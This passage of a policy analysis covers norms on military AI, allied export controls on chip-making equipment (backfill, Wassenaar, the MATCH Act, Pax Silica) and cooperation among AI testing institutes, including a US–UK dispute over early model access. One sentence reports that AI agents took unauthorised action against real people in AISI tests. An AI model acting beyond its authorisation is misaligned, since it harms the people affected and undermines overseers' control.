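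The rule on submarines was a treaty obligation and still failed. Under a 1936 protocol, which Germany joined that year, a submarine could not sink a merchant ship until it had put the passengers and crew in a place of safety, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted a search. Lifeboats counted as safe only if the weather was good enough and land or another ship was near. Germany abandoned the restrictions in stages within about a year after war broke out in 1939. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

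Submarines survive by hiding, but the rule required them to surface, where a merchant ship could ram them, shoot at them or radio their position. They also had no room on board for the people they were supposed to rescue. Sinking merchant ships was one of the few ways to defeat an island country, so a navy gave up the most by following the rule when the war was most serious. The judges at Nuremberg found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the rule, but they did not base his sentence on that violation, partly because Britain and the United States had done similar things.

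A requirement that a person approve every drone strike looks worryingly like the submarine rule, because approval needs a radio link, which the enemy can jam or trace. The drones that hit Zaporizhzhia had no antennas. Limits on where and for how long a drone may search, and on what kinds of target it may attack, preserve most of its military advantage, so armies are more likely to follow them. Unlike the negotiators of the laser ban, though, today's negotiators are trying to restrict weapons that armies already use.

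### Whether norms bind only the well-behaved

Critics say that norms restrain only governments that would have behaved well anyway. A simple model shows what would have to be true for them to be right. An army keeps to a norm if

c < s + p × L

where c is the cost of complying, s is what the army gains from complying regardless of anyone's reaction, p is the chance that partners notice a breach, and L is the value of what they would then withhold. Testing target-recognition software, for example, costs time but also saves ammunition and friendly troops. If p × L is about zero, the critics are right, and only armies for which c is already below s will comply. A norm changes conduct when c is above s by less than p × L.

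If partners notice three breaches in ten, they must withhold something worth more than about 3.3 times the net cost (c − s). That seems possible for a rule that delays a system by a few weeks, because shared intelligence is very valuable. It was impossible for the submarine rule, because Germany had no law-abiding partner whose help was worth more to it than the blockade of Britain.

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) expect American courts and officials to enforce any agreement while the Chinese Communist Party makes sure that nobody enforces it in China. They also think China wants arms control because it is behind and slowing everyone else down would help it catch up. They argue that verification would be nearly impossible because the same model can write both legal briefs and phishing campaigns. They say the AI model Claude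 wrote most of the section containing this verification argument.

They are persuasive about treaties that would cap the abilities of models. Inspectors can't count abilities the way they count missiles, and a country that honoured the cap while others didn't would fall behind. But the norms discussed here mostly concern conduct, which leaves some evidence. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia could examine the drones' parts and note the lack of radio signals without access to Russian software.

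Their evidence about China's intentions is also indirect, consisting mainly of China's record on trade agreements and comparisons with the Soviet Union and post-Versailles Germany. China's record on military norms is mixed. It joined the laser ban, endorsed the first REAIM text and agreed to the nuclear statement with Biden, but it did not endorse the second or third REAIM text. It may well have accepted only commitments that required little sacrifice. That is a reason to expect China to keep a norm when doing so is easy, and to prepare for a breach when it isn't.

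A norm can be useful even if it does not restrain China. Testing and legal review reduce the errors that kill civilians or an army's own soldiers, whatever the enemy does. The critics' case is much stronger against limits that would make an army slower or weaker in a fight, and a government should not accept those unless its rivals do too.

### Norms among allies and rules that include rivals

Allies can agree on more detailed norms than rivals can. They can compare test methods, set the same conditions for suppliers and see one another's systems in joint exercises, which raises the chance of noticing a breach. Their trust in one another can also support joint export licensing rules. If the United States takes part, an allied norm can slow careless use of AI by some of the world's best-equipped armed forces, though it does not directly slow a Russian drone unit.

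Rules that include rivals are most useful where the danger comes from both sides' systems reacting to each other. An American promise to keep people in charge of nuclear warnings is much more useful if Russia and China make it too. The A Coruña text suggests that states consider crisis-communication arrangements to prevent unintended escalation. Rivals could set these up without trusting each other or revealing how their software works.

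States that want a binding treaty on autonomous weapons could leave the Convention and negotiate without the countries that object, as others did over landmines in 1997. Such a treaty can stigmatise a weapon even among states that don't join, but it is harder to sustain when a member fears a neighbour that never joined. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that recent withdrawals from the landmine ban over Russian threats were part of the background to the Geneva talks. Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania all left, while Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed. Each of the five had to explain its decision and wait six months for its withdrawal to take effect. Political declarations have no such requirements, so a government can abandon one without telling anyone.

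## How allies coordinate export controls and model tests

An export control does little if another country sells the buyer the same thing. Officials call this backfill, and allies coordinate their controls mainly to prevent it. Allied governments depend on one another in model testing too, both for access to models and for trustworthy results.

### Backfill between two suppliers

Suppose two allied countries each make a machine that a hostile country wants, and either could fill the whole order. The sale earns 10, which they split if both sell. Once the buyer has the machine, each ally loses 14 in security, whoever sold it. The table shows one country's result for each combination of choices, first for this sale and then for one worth 20.

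| | The other refuses | The other sells |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sale worth 10: refuse | 0 | −14 |
| Sale worth 10: sell | −4 | −9 |
| Sale worth 20: refuse | 0 | −14 |
| Sale worth 20: sell | 6 | −4 |

When the sale is worth 10, a country that expects its partner to refuse should refuse too, because selling alone would cost it 4. If it expects the partner to sell, the harm will happen anyway, and refusing only gives up 5 in revenue. The choice depends on trust. If q is the probability that the partner refuses, refusing is better when

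−14(1 − q) > −4q − 9(1 − q)

which means q must be above 5/9, or about 56 percent.

When the sale is worth 20, each country does better by selling, whatever its partner does. Both therefore sell and lose 4 each, although both would have been better off if neither had sold.

Assurance, such as shared licence records or inspections, can solve the first problem by raising q. It can't solve the second, because there a country would sell even if it were certain that its partner wouldn't. Solving that problem takes a payment for refusing or a penalty for selling. If either is more than 6, refusing is the better choice for a country that trusts its partner to refuse. If it is more than 10, refusing is better whatever the partner does. Somebody has to keep making the payments, whereas a penalty that deters every sale never has to be imposed. But an ally may resent the penalty, or redesign its product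 to escape it.

Allies also have more reason to hold back when they face the choice to sell every year. A country that sells alone gains 6 once, but if its partner responds by selling every year from then on, the first country loses 4 a year and is worse off overall by the third year.

Allies may also disagree about the danger. Even if a sale is worth only 10, a country that puts the harm to its own security at 8 instead of 14 gains 2 by selling alone. The United States thinks it might have to fight China, and the Netherlands mostly doesn't, so the two could reach different decisions about the same machine without either acting in bad faith.

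### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement's lists underlie many national export controls. Its 42 members decide by consensus, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, so a single member can block a change to the lists. Each government makes its own licensing decisions, but a member that approves a sensitive sale that another has refused within the past three years is supposed to notify the others within 60 days. The notice helps them detect when a member undercuts another's refusal, but it doesn't prevent the sale.

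Russia is a member, and since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 it has vetoed several additions to the lists. It has also kept out Montenegro, a NATO member, according to The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control*. The other members can't easily expel Russia because, as WorldECR (2024) notes, Russia would not vote for its own removal. China has never joined.

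SIPRI reports that the Arrangement's members have managed incremental updates despite the vetoes. The Arrangement remains useful for older technology whose control nobody disputes, but allies have had to make rules elsewhere for new chip-making and quantum equipment. The United States has also put less into the Arrangement. According to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, BIS has restricted staff travel to Arrangement meetings and lost experienced negotiators.

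### Matching national controls

Since Russia began blocking updates to the Wassenaar Arrangement's control lists, groups of allies have agreed informally on what to control and then written the controls into their national laws. In September 2024 the United States, the Netherlands and Japan expanded their controls on chip technology on three successive days, according to CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*. Finland and Norway followed within a month. The American rule rewarded countries with equivalent controls by letting them receive many of the newly listed items without a US licence.

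The Dutch and Japanese governments' actions in September 2024 suggest that they can control items that are not on the Wassenaar lists, contrary to the claim in *New Momentum, Old Problems*. Such controls may take longer, though, and face more opposition at home.

This method's weakness is that the national lists don't match exactly. France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and several other EU members adopted lists that may differ in wording, legal form and coverage, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*. An exporter might therefore need a licence in one country but not in its neighbour. The European Commission reduced the problem with a common list that includes items EU members supported but that were blocked in the international regimes. The list was published on 14 November 2025, according to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation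 2021/821 for 2025*. Member states still issue the licences, so they can reach different decisions even when they use the same list.

### Dutch and Japanese chip-making machines

Coordination matters most for the machines that make chips, because a few companies in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan dominate the market. The Dutch company ASML leads in lithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon. It is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet machines, and under American pressure the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. The current dispute is about an older type, immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. A factory can use them to make fairly advanced chips by exposing each layer several times, but this is slow and spoils more chips.

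The United States restricted exports of its own chip-making equipment in October 2022, then pressed Japan and the Netherlands to follow. The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023, and the Japanese and Dutch controls took effect that summer and autumn. The Netherlands has tightened its rules several times since, according to *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* (Stan, 2026).

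These controls still allowed a lot of legal trade. The Vandenberg Coalition's *MATCH Act Primer* (2026), which argues for tighter rules, says that China has imported hundreds of immersion DUV machines from the Netherlands and that the machines need constant servicing by ASML. ASML therefore keeps some influence over them after delivery, which Nvidia doesn't have over a chip in a Chinese data centre.

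The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, says European controls are effective and that there is no leakage. He and the bill's American supporters may mean different things by leakage. Selling an older DUV machine to a Chinese factory can comply with Dutch law and still count as backfill in Washington's view.

### The MATCH Act

The United States can try to control foreign-made chipmaking machines through the Foreign Direct Product Rule. It used a version of the rule in 2020 to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei. All of the relevant Dutch and Japanese machines depend on some American technology, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. A company that broke the rule could face fines or lose access to American technology. Until now, the United States has generally given the Dutch and Japanese time to adopt their own controls.

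The *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, introduced in the House of Representatives on 2 April, would require US officials to start talks with allied supplier countries immediately. Officials would ask these countries to stop selling the listed equipment to China and other countries of concern, and to stop supplying or servicing certain Chinese factories. After 150 days, officials would have to certify that every supplier country had complied or name those that hadn't. The United States would then apply its own controls to equipment from the named countries. Officials could extend the 150-day deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking concrete steps.

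The bill covers every immersion DUV machine, however old, and defines servicing to include remote software updates and training. It exempts existing factories in China that foreign companies own and operate. An ally that later adopted matching controls could get the American ones lifted, but they would return if the ally weakened its rules. The law would expire after five years.

In terms of the two-supplier example, the bill combines a penalty with a way for allies to avoid it. The penalty has to be large because the sales at stake are large. *New Momentum, Old Problems* says that China provided 27 percent of ASML's revenue in 2025, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion of sales are at risk. The Dutch also have to consider Chinese retaliation. After the Netherlands took control of the Chinese-owned chip company Nexperia in 2025,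 China's response disrupted supply chains and shut down Honda plants in Mexico.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). Senator Ricketts's office (2026) argues for the Senate version on military grounds, calling chip-making equipment a dual-use technology that supports China's military modernisation.

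The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands would not let others dictate its policies. His priority was to keep a US chip export control bill out of the annual defence bill, to which Congress was considering attaching it, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). If it passes anyway, he plans to ask Washington not to enforce it and to consider countermeasures with the EU, according to Ma (2026), *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*, which cites Reuters. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers four days later. "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed," Šefčovič said afterwards, as quoted in Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). On 2 December the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise", according to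 Chen (2026), *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’*.

The campaign had not succeeded by 9 December. On 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported a possible delay, but the negotiated defence bill released late that day included the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act. According to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), Bloomberg expected Congress to adopt the new controls within days. Both chambers still had to vote.

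*New Momentum, Old Problems* estimates that Chinese lithography machines meet only about 1 percent of the country's needs, so Chinese factories would have trouble replacing ASML's machines if export controls cut off sales and servicing. They would feel the loss of servicing first, because it affects machines they already own. Any effect on China's army would come later, through the civilian companies that supply its AI models.

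CSIS draws the opposite conclusion from China's dependence, arguing that continued exports preserve American influence. But that influence matters little if nobody is willing to use it, and Chinese rules already push factories to buy half their equipment at home. CSIS argues more persuasively that cutting off Chinese memory makers, which rely heavily on ASML, could raise prices during a worldwide shortage.

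The United States has made its own demand harder to defend. It cleared 879,000 AI chips for sale to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and it has kept its Affiliates Rule suspended since November 2025 as part of a trade truce. A Dutch minister therefore has reason to doubt that the United States will keep restraining its own companies if the Netherlands restrains ASML, and that doubt lowers q in the two-supplier example.

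### Pax Silica and the November rule

Pax Silica is an American-led partnership on the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips. The State Department launched it in December 2025, and NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* names Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the Netherlands and Britain among the countries involved at the start. By June 2026 it had 24 members, and 35 countries had signed its statement on AI, according to IANS's *AI security* (2026). MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises the signatories' commitment as favouring pro-growth policies over strict regulation.

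Washington has mostly used incentives to attract members to the partnership. Its projects include $50 million for a logistics platform in Panama and an economic security zone in the Philippines. The Carnegie Endowment reports that the partnership offers trusted members access to American technology and had no licensing requirements as of March.

Pax Silica could support export controls by giving members benefits they could lose. But so far it doesn't seem to oblige them to refuse any particular sale, so a member that sells what another has restricted isn't clearly breaking a commitment.

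Membership doesn't guarantee easy access to chips either. Singapore belongs to Pax Silica, but it is one of the five countries for which the November 2026 rule requires chip licences, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026). The smuggling investigations there may justify the requirement, but it makes the partnership less attractive to countries considering joining.

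No allied government seems to have publicly opposed the November rule in its first weeks. This is only weak evidence that allies accept it, since European ministers were busy fighting the MATCH Act. The rule also mostly affects data-centre operators in South-East Asia, whereas the bill threatens Europe's most valuable listed company. Allies may object once BIS starts refusing licences.

### The network of testing institutes

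Governments began coordinating model tests much more recently. In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members share methods and run joint exercises, but they have no power to demand a model from a developer and have not promised to act on one another's results.

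In the first exercise, several institutes ran the same tests on Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 model. They found that small differences in method could change the results. Later exercises covered more languages and then AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. The American and British institutes also jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release in late 2024.

A stronger arrangement could resemble the one used for chemical regulation. Since 1981, members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have accepted one another's safety data on chemicals if laboratories follow agreed test methods and good laboratory practice. Government inspectors check the laboratories. Each country still judges the risk for itself and decides whether to allow the chemical.

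A similar agreement for AI would have to specify the exact version of the model, whether its safeguards were on, the tools it could use and how much computing power it had for each attempt. Institutes could check one another by testing the same reference model every few months. They would also need a rule on the minimum number of attempts, or they could spend weeks arguing over differences caused by chance. If a model's true success rate at a simulated attack is 20 percent, two institutes that each make ten attempts will differ by two or more successes about 39 percent of the time through chance alone.

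Secrecy is a harder obstacle. The NSA's hacking benchmark is classified, and Washington is much more likely to share it with British intelligence than with Kenya, which helped found the network. An institute that can't see the tasks can't judge whether a passing score is reassuring. Institutes may therefore have to start by accepting each other's results on unclassified tests, while a smaller group of intelligence partners exchanges results on hacking.

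If allied governments accepted one another's test results, developers could save weeks by not having to repeat a test in every country. But all of those governments could then end up relying on one laboratory's mistake. They could limit that risk by having a second institute repeat a few of the most important tests.

### The dispute over British access

Britain's AISI depends on American developers for the models it most wants to test. In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first. The company said the model was available only to a set of US organisations and that it was working with the US government to expand access. Kelly (2026) counted two occasions within a month when Anthropic did not submit a model to the institute, in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

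Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute had not had access to Anthropic's model.

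A senior American official said the US aimed to secure its own systems before sharing models with partners, and had followed this policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies". According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, President Trump had said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models, and the companies did not object. Anthropic had good reason to avoid a dispute, since the Commerce Department had forced two of its models offline in June.

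The administration's concern is understandable, because the United States would want to be the first to act on any flaws a model finds in American power grids or government networks. In AISI's own tests that July, AI agents also took unauthorised action against real people. But Britain is one of America's closest intelligence partners, and the two governments routinely share secrets at least as sensitive as software flaws.

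If Britain's AISI has to wait for a 30-day American review to end, and the developer launches the model as soon as it does, AISI's findings will come too late to affect the launch. The two governments could avoid this by testing at the same time and agreeing that the United States hears first about flaws in its own systems. The US would benefit too, because AISI has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart and may catch something the Americans miss.

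On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the decision, so American developers could again give AISI early access. Representatives for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). On 9 October the president's AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents, which Reuters took as a sign that his opposition to binding requirements was softening. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reported that the British government was meanwhile preparing to call for international regulation.

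After the reversal, Britain's access to models still depends on voluntary cooperation by companies that another government can pressure. The US government had interrupted that access without changing any law. A written agreement between the two governments could set out when AISI gets a model, what it may publish and how much notice it gets before access stops.

### Access in exchange for norms on use

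Some proposals would offer chips or models on easier terms to countries that accept rules on their use. De Luca-Baratta and Curtis would exempt countries from their proposed restrictions on military AI software if those countries enforce comparable safety standards. A modest precedent is a 2023 code of conduct in which the United States and more than twenty other countries agreed to consider human rights when licensing dual-use exports. The code is voluntary, and national officials decide each licence.

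A stricter version could require a country that wants a frontier model for its armed forces to agree to test targeting software in the conditions where soldiers will use it, record each recommendation the software makes and investigate civilian deaths. If the country broke the agreement, the supplier would suspend access. This would give partners something valuable to withhold, which they lack under most existing norms on military AI.

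Suppliers could enforce such conditions more easily on models they host than on chips they have already delivered, because they can cut off access to the models. Armies will dislike hosted models, especially after the shutdown of Fable and Mythos in June, because they can't plan a defence around software that another government might switch off. If an army insists on its own copy of the weights, the supplier loses its best means of enforcement.

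Allies would also ask who decides whether a condition has been breached. The Dutch object that the MATCH Act has Washington dictating a sovereign country's policy. The same objection would apply to conditions on how the Dutch army fights. Allies might accept a joint panel more easily, provided it could also examine the United States. Such a panel seems unlikely for now, since the United States did not endorse the A Coruña text and hasn't released its findings on the Minab strike.

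Countries left outside would see the arrangement as a cartel. Ma quotes a Chinese trade researcher, Zhou Mi, who accuses Washington of placing its authority above other countries' sovereignty. The article appeared in Global Times, a Chinese state media outlet with an interest in dividing the allies, but governments with no stake in the rivalry may agree with Zhou. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offered countries peaceful nuclear technology if they gave up nuclear weapons and accepted inspections. Many have complained ever since that the nuclear powers did not keep their promise to work towards disarmament.

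Excluded countries can also look for another supplier. The Carnegie Endowment notes that traditional American partners such as the United Arab Emirates are working more with China on AI, and that governments like India's want their own systems. Huawei can't yet replace Nvidia in large volumes, so conditions on chips would have some effect for several years. Conditions on models have less effect, because an army that rejects them can download a Chinese open-weight model only months behind.

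Suppliers would probably achieve the most by setting a few conditions that outsiders can check, for military customers who need the best model and have no equal alternative. Even then, an ally at war could expect its supplier to hesitate before cutting off access, since that might help the enemy more than it would protect civilians.
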